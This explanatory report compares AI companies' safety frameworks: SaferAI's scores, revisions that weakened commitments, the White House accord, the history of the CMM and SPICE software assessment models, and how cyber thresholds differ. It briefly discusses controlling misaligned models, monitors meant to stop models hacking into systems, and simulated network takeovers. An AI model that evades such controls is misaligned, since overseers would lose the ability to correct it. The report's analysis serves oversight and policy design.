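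Observers disagree about how well the regime works. Offshore Engineer reports a survey in which 76% of respondents thought that such goal-setting rules did most to improve safety, but the respondents came from the industry that benefits from the freedom these rules allow. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, the British industry told Parliament that verification made such an accident less likely in British waters. Charles Woolfson, a critic of the industry, argued that oil companies had exploited goal-setting to win wide discretion, and had in effect vetoed successive regulations in negotiation with the regulator. If he is right, the least willing company can get its way under this system too, by pressing the regulator rather than other companies.

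Cullen's point about outdated rules applies even more to AI, which changes faster than oil platforms do. But the case for a separate argument each time is weaker for AI, because the leading models raise much the same worries about cyberattacks and biological weapons, whereas platforms differ physically from one another. The regime also needs a regulator that can tell a good argument from a bad one. Fire and gas explosions are well understood, but few governments have people who could judge a claim about what Alder-3 might do.

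### SaferAI's scores for twelve frameworks

AI companies have been writing their own frameworks since 2023, mostly without a regulator to accept or refuse them. The SaferAI study by Stelling and colleagues is the most detailed check of what this arrangement has produced.

The researchers adapted their 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria fall under four headings, each worth a quarter of the total score. Under each heading, they gave more weight to the criteria they thought more important. Anthropic, for example, scored 26, 21, 41 and 49 percent under the four headings, so its overall score was 34 percent.

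A company could get 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent on each criterion. It got 0 if its framework didn't mention the subject, 50 if it described a structured approach with important gaps, and 100 if its approach was exemplary. Companies scored higher for writing "we will" than for writing "we may consider". Anthropic got 75 on having a senior executive in charge of risk, for its Responsible Scaling Officer. Microsoft got 25 for a Chief Responsible AI Officer whose duties it had not clearly defined, and eight companies got 0. One researcher scored the first three headings and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all 780 scores for consistency.

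The "peer ceiling" in the table is the score of an imaginary company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion.

| Heading | Lowest | Median | Highest | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 7% (Cohere, Naver, Microsoft) | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 5% (Cohere) | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards) | 5% (xAI) | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
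| Risk governance | 7% (Cohere) | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 8% (Cohere) | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The researchers deliberately chose an aspirational benchmark, based on industries with decades of practice, so the low totals alone don't show that separate frameworks are a mistake. The pattern within the scores is more useful because it is relevant to each of the arguments above.

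Companies have taken different approaches to safety. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five that the researchers count as leading in capability (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta) scored highest. G42, an AI company based in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90 for having a management risk committee, while nine companies scored 0. NVIDIA holds regular safety drills. xAI published a five-step account of how someone might use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon, the only risk model of its kind in the twelve frameworks.

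But the companies have mostly not copied each other's good ideas. The peer ceiling is three times the median, and the gap is widest in governance, where banks and nuclear operators have long used risk committees and internal audits. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0 on internal audit, and immature science can't explain that. It better explains the low scores in risk analysis, where even the peer ceiling is only 39 percent and, as Stelling and colleagues suggest, the necessary methods may not exist yet.

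The experiments are also weak because no one measures their outcomes. The study scores whether a framework describes a practice, not whether the practice works, so readers can't tell from it whether Naver's test schedule catches more problems than Microsoft's.

The blind-spot argument is weaker, because twelve companies writing separately all left the same gap. Nine of them scored 0 on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet, and the other three scored no more than 10. The companies were almost as weak on keeping control of a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, with a median score of 6 percent for measures against that risk. Every company scored below 25 on stating how much risk it would accept, and none promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

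The researchers based these scores only on the written frameworks, so a company with good safety practices scores badly if it documents them poorly, and one that breaks its promises can score well. xAI released its model Grok 4 without publishing the evaluation results its framework had promised. SaferAI also helped to write G42's framework, which came third. Other raters rank the companies differently. AI Lab Watch, a public scorecard, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent, while SaferAI scored Meta one point above Google DeepMind. Small differences between companies therefore mean little, but only a very large scoring error could explain the gap between 18 and 54.

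### What companies changed in their own texts

If separate frameworks are experiments, revisions should show companies learning. xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks during Stelling and colleagues' study, and the researchers tracked how the revisions affected the scores.

In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to outside testing of its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in an emergency. In the August version, xAI dropped the commitment to outside testing and said only that it "may" notify law enforcement. It also removed the draft's specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July, had already exceeded them in cyber tests.

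Google DeepMind made several definitions in its safety framework vaguer between versions 2.0 and 3.0. The threshold for AI that substantially accelerates AI research had given a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example, but in version 3.0 it refers only to acceleration "from historical rates". The framework had also named three internal councils with a role in safety decisions, and version 3.0 replaced their names with an "appropriate governance function".

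The beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework included a dedicated programme to look for new categories of risk, but the later version that SaferAI scored had no such commitment.

Some of these changes may have been sensible. A company can improve what it does while simplifying what it publishes, and a number that looked precise may have been a bad one. Stelling and colleagues complain that, without a record of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't tell whether a company is learning or backsliding.

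In February 2026, version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy removed the company's commitments to pause on its own if its safeguards fell short. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Stelling and colleagues also link the change to the view that overly rigid commitments can distort risk assessment. If crossing a threshold automatically triggers a costly halt, the people running the test have a strong reason to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it.

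The earlier promise was also conditional. Version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival had developed the same dangerous capability without equivalent protection, as long as Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate.

OpenAI has a similar clause, and Google DeepMind added one in version 3.0. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible, so it too depends on what other companies have released. When one company lowers its standards under such a clause, the others may do the same. Separate frameworks can therefore sink to the level of the least willing company without any negotiation, which is what their defenders fear from a shared text.

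An offshore operator would have needed the regulator's acceptance before making a material change of this kind. Unlike the others, Anthropic published an explanation, but nobody outside the company had the power to reject the change.

### The White House accord

The newest arrangement is the September accord between the White House and Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA. It gives the companies common headings and leaves each to fill in the content.

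The "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", as Mascellino calls it, and the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" are almost certainly the same document. Juan Londono (2026) uses the second name in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Duball also uses it, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, for a four-point text that the same six companies signed after the same meeting with Trump.

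The accord has four layers. Each company should have:

1. internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they are aligned, and to stop them from hacking into systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator, who also assesses the controls;
4. an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from all of them.

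Some of this would fill gaps. SaferAI had given Anthropic 25 percent for internal audit, Google DeepMind and xAI 10 percent each, and OpenAI, Meta and NVIDIA 0. For board oversight of risk, it had given OpenAI 90 percent, Anthropic 25 percent, and the other four signatories 10 percent or less.

The text originally had no dates. In early December the companies agreed on some with a White House task force, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports. (SpaceX, which owns xAI, appears in xAI's place.)

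| What each company has agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to keep watch on the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Say which technical controls it plans to introduce, and when | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check that it is complying | 31 January 2027 |

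The auditors have no set date for finishing their work, and there is no penalty for missing any of these deadlines. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Londono sees a path towards self-regulation and thinks the document is in many ways a positive step, though it leaves questions open. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu, and Zuckerberg used the same words.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so the accord could eventually lead to a shared framework. For now, it resembles the offshore regime mostly in its headings. A regulator can keep an offshore operator's platform closed, whereas under the accord the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board. Alder could hire its auditor on 31 December, adopt a limit of 20 successful attacks as its minimum internal standard on 31 January, and meet both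 deadlines. An auditor who thought 20 was too lax could tell Alder's board, but would have no agreed limit to cite.

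## How software engineering consortia built common assessment models

The US Defense Department had a similar problem in the 1980s. It bought software from competing firms, but its officials had no agreed way to tell which firms worked carefully. A group of contractors set up and jointly funded the Software Productivity Consortium, while the Defense Department funded the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. The institute built the assessment model that became standard, and the consortium taught its members how to do well on it. This history is good evidence that rivals can share a framework, but weaker evidence that they can build one by themselves.

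### Fourteen rivals share a laboratory

The Software Productivity Consortium began in 1985. *Defense Contractor Contributions to the Software Productivity Consortium* (1989), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, lists 14 members, including Boeing, Lockheed, General Dynamics, McDonnell Douglas and Northrop. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Carlsbad Was a Finalist for Firm, But Nobody Knew*, the founders talked to governors and senators while looking for a site and chose Fairfax County, Virginia.

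In *Software Productivity Consortium*, a talk from around 2000, the consortium's president, Schaer, recalled that each founding company put in $3 million for three years. GAO counted $28.6 million from the 14 firms between 1985 and 1987, or about $2 million each, so the $3 million was probably each firm's total and not a yearly payment.

The firms charged $22.5 million of this to government contracts as overhead, so taxpayers probably covered more than three-quarters of the cost. GAO objected that 13 of the 14 firms had not classified their payments as research. Contractors could recover only a limited amount of what they spent on research for future products, but there was no such limit on spending to improve their own production methods. The Defense Department had accepted the firms' classification in 1986, but GAO and a panel of the department's own technical experts thought the work was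 research. Because the firms passed on so much of the cost, the early years don't clearly show whether rivals will pay for joint work with their own money.

The members' licence agreement dealt with competition directly. Each firm could use the consortium's results in its own products, even if those products competed with another member's. (The consortium also filed a notice under a law on cooperative research, as the Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (1994) records.)

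At first only large companies belonged. In the mid-1990s the consortium added a cheaper class of membership because, according to Schaer, it was missing smaller firms' ideas. Baseline, a magazine for technology managers, published the fees from around 2003.

| Class of member | Intended for | Yearly fee | What the member got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Smaller firms, typically with less than $100 million a year in business | $25,000 | Some training guides, consulting and products |
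| Service | Firms trying out the consortium | $100,000 | Some training guides, consulting and products |
| Full | Large firms | $100,000 plus an amount based on sales | Everything, plus a seat on the board and one on the committee that directed research |

NCR, a computer company with $6 billion in sales, paid $200,000 for a full membership. This arrangement gave control to the firms that paid most, and the founders of the proposed AI standards body would presumably have similar control at the start.

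The staff, who numbered about 90 by 2003, did little basic research. Schaer described their job as taking something like a 1,200-page doctoral thesis and turning it into a method that an engineer could use at a desk. They tracked new techniques, packaged the promising ones as tools or courses, and revised them after hearing from members. Each cycle took six to eighteen months. Some of these efforts failed. For example, the staff were proud of their interactive CDs, but then found that some companies wanted videoconferences, others lunchtime seminars, and others videotapes to use in the evening.

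### Why members held back their data, and what changed

Members also wanted to know how they compared with each other, but Schaer said the consortium had struggled with this more than with almost anything else. If Lockheed Martin raised its productivity by 50 percent with a new way of automating tests, for example, it would not want to tell Boeing.

By about 2000, he reported, companies had become much more willing to exchange fairly detailed figures. He attributed this to the fact that they were now improving every year. A rival that learned what Lockheed had done last year still couldn't work out what Lockheed would do next year, so there was less reason to keep the figures secret.

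The consortium's handling of the data probably helped too. Washington Technology's *Software consortium offers helping hand on thorny technical problems* (2010) describes a firewall around each member's information. Staff reported what they had learned without revealing anything of competitive value. John Gilligan of SRA, which had joined for help with its assessments, found it useful to compare his company with other contractors because he could see that they were having the same problems.

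Schaer's explanation gives some hope for AI, where methods also go out of date quickly. But his members were sharing good news about productivity. An AI company that reports a failed safety test may lose customers or prompt a regulator to intervene, and the report can still hurt the company after it has trained a newer model.

### How to compare two contractors

The assessment model came from the customer's side. *A Technical History of the SEI* (Druffel, 2017) is the Software Engineering Institute's own account, and naturally a favourable one. By 1982 a Defense Department task force had identified software management as a major problem. Some firms produced working software fairly consistently, but few people had written down what those firms did differently.

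In 1986 the US Air Force and MITRE, a non-profit that advises the government, asked the institute for a way to assess software contractors. The institute had just hired Watts Humphrey, a retiring IBM executive. IBM had already compared its own sites to learn why some delivered more predictably than others, and the institute built on that work. It then held workshops with software specialists from the military, the defence industry, commercial companies and universities to agree on which practices consistently led to better results.

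The institute quickly produced a crude first version, published in 1987, with a questionnaire, a five-level scale and short guidelines for judging the answers. Contractors and officials liked it but wanted more precise definitions, so the institute used the results of early assessments to write them. This work led to the Capability Maturity Model (CMM), whose standard version appeared in 1993.

The institute also faced a conflict familiar to anyone designing AI audits. It had promised the contractors to keep what it learned about them confidential, since they would not otherwise have shown it their problems. Then the Air Force asked for a way to see how mature its contractors were. Druffel calls this "a serious dilemma". The institute responded by creating two methods. In an assessment, a team helped a company find its own weaknesses. In an evaluation, a government team examined a bidder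 and used the result to choose suppliers, monitor contracts or award bonuses. The Software Engineering Institute's *Capability Maturity Model* (1993) has a section on the differences.

The two methods sometimes gave different results for the same model, so in 1995 the institute issued common requirements for both. Alder would face the same problem as the contractors, because it would show more to an assessor who reported only to Alder than to one whose report could stop the sale of Alder-3.

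### Five levels and eighteen process areas

The CMM gives a whole organisation a maturity level from 1 to 5, which indicates how disciplined its engineering processes are. *An Empirical Review of Software Process Assessments* (El Emam and Goldenson, 1999) names the levels.

| Level | Name | What the organisation does | Key process areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Initial | Works ad hoc, and depends on the efforts of individuals | None |
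| 2 | Repeatable | Plans and tracks each project, so that it can repeat an earlier success | 6, including project planning and configuration management (control over versions and changes) |
| 3 | Defined | Has one standard process, which every project adapts | 7, including training and peer reviews |
| 4 | Managed | Measures its processes and products, and uses the figures to control them | 2, including software quality management |
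| 5 | Optimizing | Uses the measurements to keep improving | 3, including defect prevention |

A key process area is a group of related practices that an organisation needs at a given level. The model has 18 of these areas, each with a few goals (52 in all), and describes 316 activities that would normally achieve those goals. An organisation may do things differently as long as it meets the goals.

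The order of the levels reflects a theory about how organisations improve. A company that doesn't control its versions will struggle to measure its defects, because it can't be sure which version had them. So the model puts version control at level 2 and statistical measurement at level 4. The theory is plausible, but an earlier theory of stages, which El Emam and Goldenson describe, gave reason for caution. Richard Nolan derived it in the 1970s from the computing budgets of three firms. It got into the textbooks, but later researchers mostly failed to confirm its predictions.

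### From interviews to a grade

An assessment under this design, which its users usually call an appraisal, goes roughly as follows:

1. The organisation and the lead assessor agree on the scope, meaning which departments and which process areas the team will examine.
2. The organisation matches its own documents to the model's practices and hands over the evidence.
3. The team reads the documents and interviews managers and engineers, spending most of its time where the evidence is unclear.
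4. The team decides whether the organisation meets each goal. A process area passes only if the organisation meets all of its goals.
5. The organisation reaches a level only if every process area at that level, and at every level below it, has passed.

CrossTalk, a journal of defence software engineering, reported in February 2002 on eight trial appraisals under CMMI, the CMM's successor. Teams spent an average of 5.3 hours on site for each process area. A level 3 appraisal covered 18 areas in that model, so it would take about 95 hours on site, plus preparation. Less demanding types of appraisal, some taking only hours, couldn't produce an official level.

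In the same issue, the staff of a US Air Force office that managed aircraft for special operations described being appraised. The appraisal covered 17 process areas in two weeks, and the team had to review more than 112 documents. The staff thought about ten areas would have been more reasonable. They had also sent out their own survey so late that most people ignored it.

### SPICE and its separate grades

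A rival design came from SPICE, an international project that started in 1993 and led to the standard ISO/IEC 15504. El Emam and Goldenson cite an estimate that assessors carried out about 1,250 assessments with the unfinished standard between September 1996 and June 1998.

SPICE gives each process its own capability level, from 0 to 5, while the CMM gives the whole organisation one maturity level. A process stays at level 0 until it achieves its purpose, which puts it at level 1. At level 2 the organisation also plans and checks the work and controls the documents it produces, and at level 3 it follows a standard process. Level 4 adds statistical control, and level 5 adds continual improvement.

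To reach these levels, a process must have certain attributes. There is one attribute at level 1 and two at each higher level. The assessor rates each attribute by how far the organisation has achieved it:

- **Not achieved:** up to 15 percent
- **Partially achieved:** more than 15 and up to 50 percent
- **Largely achieved:** more than 50 and up to 85 percent
- **Fully achieved:** more than 85 percent

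A process reaches a level when its attributes at that level are at least largely achieved and all attributes below that level are fully achieved. An assessor usually has to estimate the percentages from documents and interviews, so they are less exact than they look. How well two assessors agree on them is a separate question.

### One small firm under both designs

Suppose a firm called Hazel has 20 employees and writes control software for water pumps. It plans its projects well, keeps good records of what its customers want, and checks its own work. It uses no subcontractors, so the part of the model that covers them doesn't apply. Its reviews of new code are excellent.

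When a customer reports an urgent fault, Hazel's programmers sometimes change the live software directly and don't record the change. Six of the last 20 changes did not go through the proper procedure.

Under the CMM, one goal of configuration management is to control changes to the organisation's software. Hazel doesn't meet that goal, so it fails the process area. Level 2 requires that area, so Hazel is graded level 1, the same as a firm with no procedures at all. Its excellent code reviews belong to level 3 and don't affect the grade.

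Under SPICE, an assessor might rate four of Hazel's processes like this (F means fully achieved, L largely, P partially and N not achieved):

| Process | Achieves its purpose (level 1) | Work planned and checked (level 2) | Documents controlled (level 2) | Standard process defined (level 3) | Standard process used (level 3) | Capability level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer requirements | F | F | F | P | N | 2 |
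| Project planning | F | F | L | P | N | 2 |
| Configuration management | L | L | L | N | N | 1 |
| Code review | F | F | F | F | L | 3 |

Fourteen of 20 is 70 percent, so configuration management largely achieves its purpose. That is enough for level 1 but not for level 2, which requires the level 1 attribute to be fully achieved. Code review reaches level 3, although Hazel followed its standard procedure on only eight of its last ten projects.

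Now suppose Hazel stops the unrecorded changes. The whole firm goes from level 1 to level 2 under the CMM, but only configuration management does under SPICE.

Buyers who want to exclude bidders quickly will prefer the CMM's single number. But that number leaves out a lot of detail, and a firm near a grade boundary has a strong reason to concentrate on whatever is holding its grade down. SPICE shows buyers where the weakness is, but they then have to decide which processes matter. A shared AI framework would also have to use either a single grade or separate ones. A single grade would give Alder no credit for its careful testing because of its leaky filter, while separate grades would let Alder advertise the testing without mentioning the filter.

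### The frameworks quagmire

The CMM's success attracted imitators. El Emam and Goldenson list separate maturity models for requirements, testing, measurement, maintenance, systems engineering and staff management. They also list one for telecommunications companies and a few general rivals to the CMM. Some of the models came from the Software Engineering Institute itself, often because a customer had asked for one.

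In *Evolution of the frameworks quagmire*, Sarah Sheard (2001) blamed the confusion over frameworks on standards bodies, government organisations and professional societies competing for influence over particular markets. Sheard worked at the Software Productivity Consortium, which had set up a website in 1997 to help companies see which frameworks mattered and how they were related. She wrote that the confusion had discouraged many organisations from seeking accreditation at all. Engineers wondered whether they would spend their time arguing over interpretation instead of making improvements.

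In CrossTalk, Sheard gives two examples of the trouble this caused. Departments of the Federal Aviation Administration used separate maturity models for software, systems engineering and software purchasing until the agency combined the three into its own model in 1997. Some auditors had also told companies to organise their quality manuals exactly like ISO 9000, a general standard for quality management. Those companies then had trouble complying with the CMM as well, and ISO 9000 changed in 2000.

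She advised companies to stop rewriting everything for each new model. A company should write down its processes in whatever way suited its business, then draw up a table showing which of them satisfied which requirement. When a new model appeared, the company would only have to fill the gaps, because most models had similar requirements.

AI companies have already begun to write multiple frameworks. OpenAI, for example, wrote a second one for legal compliance. A shared framework would reduce this work, rather than add to it, only if lawmakers and customers accepted it in place of their own requirements.

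### Three models become one

In 1998 the Defense Department and a committee of the National Defense Industrial Association, which represents defence contractors, sponsored a project to merge the most important models. Government, industry and the Software Engineering Institute took part. They released Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI) in August 2000 and a corrected version in January 2002.

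CrossTalk published a count of what went in and what came out.

| Model | Process areas | Goals | Practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software CMM (draft of version 2) | 19 | 62 | 318 |
| Systems engineering standard EIA/IS 731 | 19 | 77 | 383 |
| Integrated product development CMM (draft) | 23 | 60 | 865 |
| All three added together | 61 | 199 | 1,566 |
| CMMI version 1.1 | 24 | 75 | 458 |

The merged model had fewer than a third as many practices as its three sources combined, because the sources overlapped so much. This supports the claim that a shared framework reduces training, at least for companies that would otherwise have to learn several. But the merged model had 45 percent more practices than the released software model, which had 316. Firms that had used only the software model worried that appraisals would take longer.

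The hardest disagreement was over the choice that Hazel's case illustrates. Software engineers were used to a single grade for the organisation, while systems engineers were used to a separate grade for each process. The project published the same content in both arrangements and let each organisation pick one. Mike Phillips, who managed the project for the institute, called this probably the most controversial decision about version 1.1. It made the model more complicated, but it let both groups keep working the way they were used to.

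Two other decisions helped the merger last. A board with members from government, industry and the institute controlled changes, and for version 1.1 it agreed to fix only what was broken. It deleted one goal and two practices, and the project planned no further updates for three years. These limits protected companies that had already started using the model.

The institute also retired the software CMM. It stopped training new assessors for it after December 2003, and existing assessors had until December 2005 to switch. Companies could keep using the old model, but would soon have had difficulty finding anyone to give them an official grade. The merger worked partly because the owner of the most popular model was willing to withdraw it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would each have to do something similar for a shared framework to replace their own.

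Druffel reports that organisations in 74 countries had held CMMI appraisals, and that by 2013 there were about 500 certified lead appraisers. The model was therefore widely used, but these figures don't measure whether it improved the organisations' software.

### CMMI 3.0 and Automotive SPICE

Both designs are still in use. The Software Engineering Institute transferred CMMI to a new CMMI Institute in 2012. ISACA, a professional association for information technology auditors and managers, bought that institute in 2016, according to The Open Group's *Appendix A*. In 2023, ISACA released CMMI 3.0, which added material on managing data, people and remote work. The model now covers far more than software, and an organisation selects the parts that fit its business.

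SPICE has been most successful in the car industry. A modern car contains software from many suppliers, and a car maker can't easily inspect all of it. In the early 2000s, a group of mostly European car makers agreed on a version for their industry, Automotive SPICE, and began using it to choose and supervise suppliers. A supplier can therefore prepare for one kind of assessment instead of a different one for each customer. Although the car makers compete with each other, they all benefit from better suppliers.

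Version 4.0 of Automotive SPICE, published in 2023, added processes for machine learning. Suppose a supplier is building a camera system that uses a trained model to recognise pedestrians. The new processes cover five kinds of work:

- **Requirements:** The supplier states what the model must do, for example recognise 99.9 percent of pedestrians within 50 metres, including at night and in rain. (The figures are invented.)
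- **Architecture:** It designs the model and the parts around it, and sets the values that will govern training.
- **Training:** It chooses the training data, trains the model and checks it against the requirements.
- **Testing:** It tests the trained model on separate data, and tests it again in the form that will run in the car.
- **Data management:** It sets quality criteria for the data, and keeps the data consistent and traceable.

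An assessor rates each of these processes from not achieved to fully achieved, as with Hazel. This shows that an established assessment model can be extended to cover machine learning without being rebuilt. But the camera system performs a narrow task, and its developers know what they want it to do. An AI company also has to look for abilities nobody intended, such as skill at breaking into networks.

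Automotive SPICE also leaves the supplier and its customer to choose the 99.9 percent figure. An assessor checks that the supplier set a requirement and tested against it, so a supplier that set 95 percent could get the same rating.

### Why the model outlived the consortium

The Software Productivity Consortium changed its name to the Systems and Software Consortium and spent its later years largely on CMMI training, appraisals and advice. PPI's *Systems and Software Consortium, Inc (SSCI)* (2009) describes it as an organisation of more than 100 companies, government agencies and universities. Two months later, Washington Technology counted almost 20 members. The larger number may include affiliates or be out of date. The staff had shrunk from 90 in about 2003 to nearly 50.

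In July 2009 the consortium created a for-profit company, partly to win more government work. It isn't clear exactly how the consortium ended. A directory entry, *Software Productivity Consortium* (2015), lists the organisation as inactive, but under its old name.

The consortium may have declined partly because it succeeded in helping its members. Brad Antle, a former chairman, ran a company that joined to reach CMMI levels 2 and 3, which took about five years. His company reviewed the return on its membership fees every year, and he thought they were a good investment. But he also said that once a company had reached a certain level, "you wonder how important the consortium is". Kodak left in about 2003, citing limited resources.

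Unlike the consortium, the assessment model had a large customer who asked for the results. Baseline's description of the consortium's membership suggests how much this mattered. Federal contractors, technology services firms and government agencies dominated the membership, and only seven mainstream corporations belonged. Other companies could have used the CMM, but most saw it as a complicated method for the Defense Department. It may have suited large military projects better, but government contractors also had a reason to accept the complications, because a poor grade could lose them a contract.

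The customer could also be a company. Druffel quotes Thomas Davenport, a management scholar, who thought the CMM had helped software companies in India and China grow by making it easier for foreign buyers to compare them. Car makers are the equivalent buyers for Automotive SPICE.

The second advantage was a neutral host. The Defense Department chose the Software Engineering Institute partly because it could act as an "objective broker". The institute didn't bid against the contractors it assessed, so they could show it their weaknesses with less risk. The model's ownership has changed since then, but it has never belonged to a company that is assessed against it.

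The third difference was funding. The institute had long-term federal funding, which supported it during the years between the first questionnaire and the finished model. The consortium had something like a subsidy at first, but later it had to persuade each member to renew every year. A body that depends on renewals has a reason to offer its members useful services, and less reason to tell them that they have failed.

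The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI has money, since its three founders are among the richest companies in the industry. It doesn't have a neutral host, because its standards would apply first to the founders' own models. It also has no obvious equivalent of the Defense Department. Hassabis's plan to bar failing models from the American market would have supplied one, but the companies reportedly intend to start without government oversight. A few large customers, such as banks or cloud providers, could have some of the same effect if they agreed to ask for the same result.

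The software precedent is more encouraging on timing. The institute produced its first usable questionnaire in about a year and needed another six years to reach the standard version of the CMM. The Defense Department started asking contractors about their processes before the model was finished. An AI body could likewise begin with a short, rough assessment and use the results to improve it, provided that the companies accept a first version they know is flawed.

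## Whether companies' terms and thresholds can be made comparable

Even a rough first version of a shared framework needs words that every member understands the same way, which software engineers didn't always have. The Software Engineering Institute called the CMM a "reference model", and assessors compared companies with it directly. In ISO/IEC 15504, the standard that came out of SPICE, the reference model was a more abstract list of processes and levels, and assessors worked from a separate, more detailed "assessment model". In their review, El Emam and Goldenson avoided both terms and used "best practice model". They had similar trouble with "assessment", which some specialists used only for a company's examination of itself and others also used for examinations by customers.

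Shared terms prevent disputes over what was agreed. If a contract required a supplier to pass "an assessment against the reference model", a buyer used to SPICE and a supplier used to the CMM could both sign it and later find that they had agreed to different things. Shared terms also let a law or contract refer to an idea without defining it from scratch, and they let people pool incident reports, because a total means little unless everyone counts the same kind of thing.

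Cybersecurity has a successful example in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list (CVE), which has given publicly known software flaws their own numbers since 1999. Before that, two security products could use different names for the same flaw, so a customer couldn't easily tell whether both checked for it.

AI researchers now use these records too. One group built a test, CyberGym, from 1,507 tasks based on real CVE entries. Anterola and colleagues point out that experts who estimate cyber risk can consult decades of such data, while experts on biological weapons have nothing comparable. They also give the CVE number of a flaw that Anthropic's model Mythos Preview found by itself, so readers can look it up.

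A CVE number identifies a flaw but not its severity, and projects can still count different things. One project that Anterola and colleagues cite reported 203 confirmed new flaws but 118 CVE numbers. If a rival project reported 150 CVE numbers, readers couldn't conclude that it had found less, because the 203 is a count of confirmed flaws, not CVE numbers.

Some shared terms for AI now come from legislation. California and New York both define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI uses the same two numbers in its Frontier Governance Framework but leaves out serious injuries, and notes that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses the term for the most extreme harms, such as threats to human existence. A model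 that poses no catastrophic risk under a company's own definition could therefore still pose one under California's.

### Three companies' cyber thresholds

Most companies in METR's inventory have capability thresholds, but a threshold in one policy may have no counterpart in another. The table summarises how the three leading companies word their cyberattack thresholds.

| Company and level | What the model must do | Compared with what |
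|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No cyber threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy | – |
| Google DeepMind, "Cyber uplift level 1" | Help with high-impact cyberattacks enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |
| OpenAI, "High" | Remove bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, including by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Not stated |
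| OpenAI, "Critical" | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal | Not stated |

OpenAI defines its threshold by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind defines its own by the harm that would follow if people used the model. The invented model Alder-3 took over a simulated network in 14 of 50 runs. If the network was reasonably hardened, that is strong evidence that Alder-3 has reached OpenAI's High level. To apply Google DeepMind's threshold, an assessor would also need to know how much extra damage criminals would do with the model. If extortionists can already break into plenty of companies, and their main difficulty is finding victims who will pay, easier break-ins might add too little harm for Alder-3 to meet Google DeepMind's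 threshold, even though it meets OpenAI's.

Suppose instead that Birch's model can't carry out an attack, but its advice lets experienced criminals attack twice as many large companies. The extra harm could be severe even though the model has automated nothing. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the High threshold on these grounds, because AI might greatly strengthen human attackers before it could replace them. OpenAI introduces automation with the words "including by", so it may have meant automation only as an example, but two careful assessors could disagree about that.

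A case of this mismatch arose in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview both attempted a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 runs and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High, added safeguards and started an access programme for trusted users. Anterola and colleagues judge that Mythos Preview also met OpenAI's definition of High, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold.

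Anthropic did address the danger in its separate compliance framework for California's law, which covers cyber offence and sorts models into tiers. But a customer comparing the two companies' main safety policies would have found that only the weaker of the two models had triggered a formal response.

### What has changed since the July comparison

When Anterola and colleagues published their comparison on 20 July 2026, some of the texts they compared were already out of date. For Google DeepMind, they used version 3.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework*, which the company had replaced in April. Version 3.1 (2026) has the same wording for the cyber threshold, but adds "tracked" levels for significant risks below the main thresholds. These levels cover weapons of mass destruction and misalignment, but not cyberattacks.

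Anthropic's version 3.4 still has no cyber threshold, and OpenAI's two thresholds stand until the company finishes rewriting its framework.

OpenAI's governance framework, which Anterola and colleagues did not compare, has three cyber tiers. Tier 3 repeats the Critical threshold almost word for word. Tier 2 is similar to the High threshold but requires that the model give a substantial boost to "small organizations". A model that mainly helped large criminal groups might therefore count as High in one OpenAI document but fall short of Tier 2 in the other.

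### Baselines and the burden of proof

Companies could adopt the same wording and still reach different verdicts if they compared a model with different baselines. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI's baseline at its High level is the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind's is a world without generative AI. For its threshold on novel weapons, Anthropic suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

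Suppose a task takes a team 100 hours with no AI, 50 hours with the best model of 2023 and 20 hours with Alder-3. Alder-3 makes the team five times as fast as with no AI, but only two and a half times as fast as with the 2023 model. If the threshold is a threefold speed-up, Alder-3 crosses it only when the baseline is no AI.

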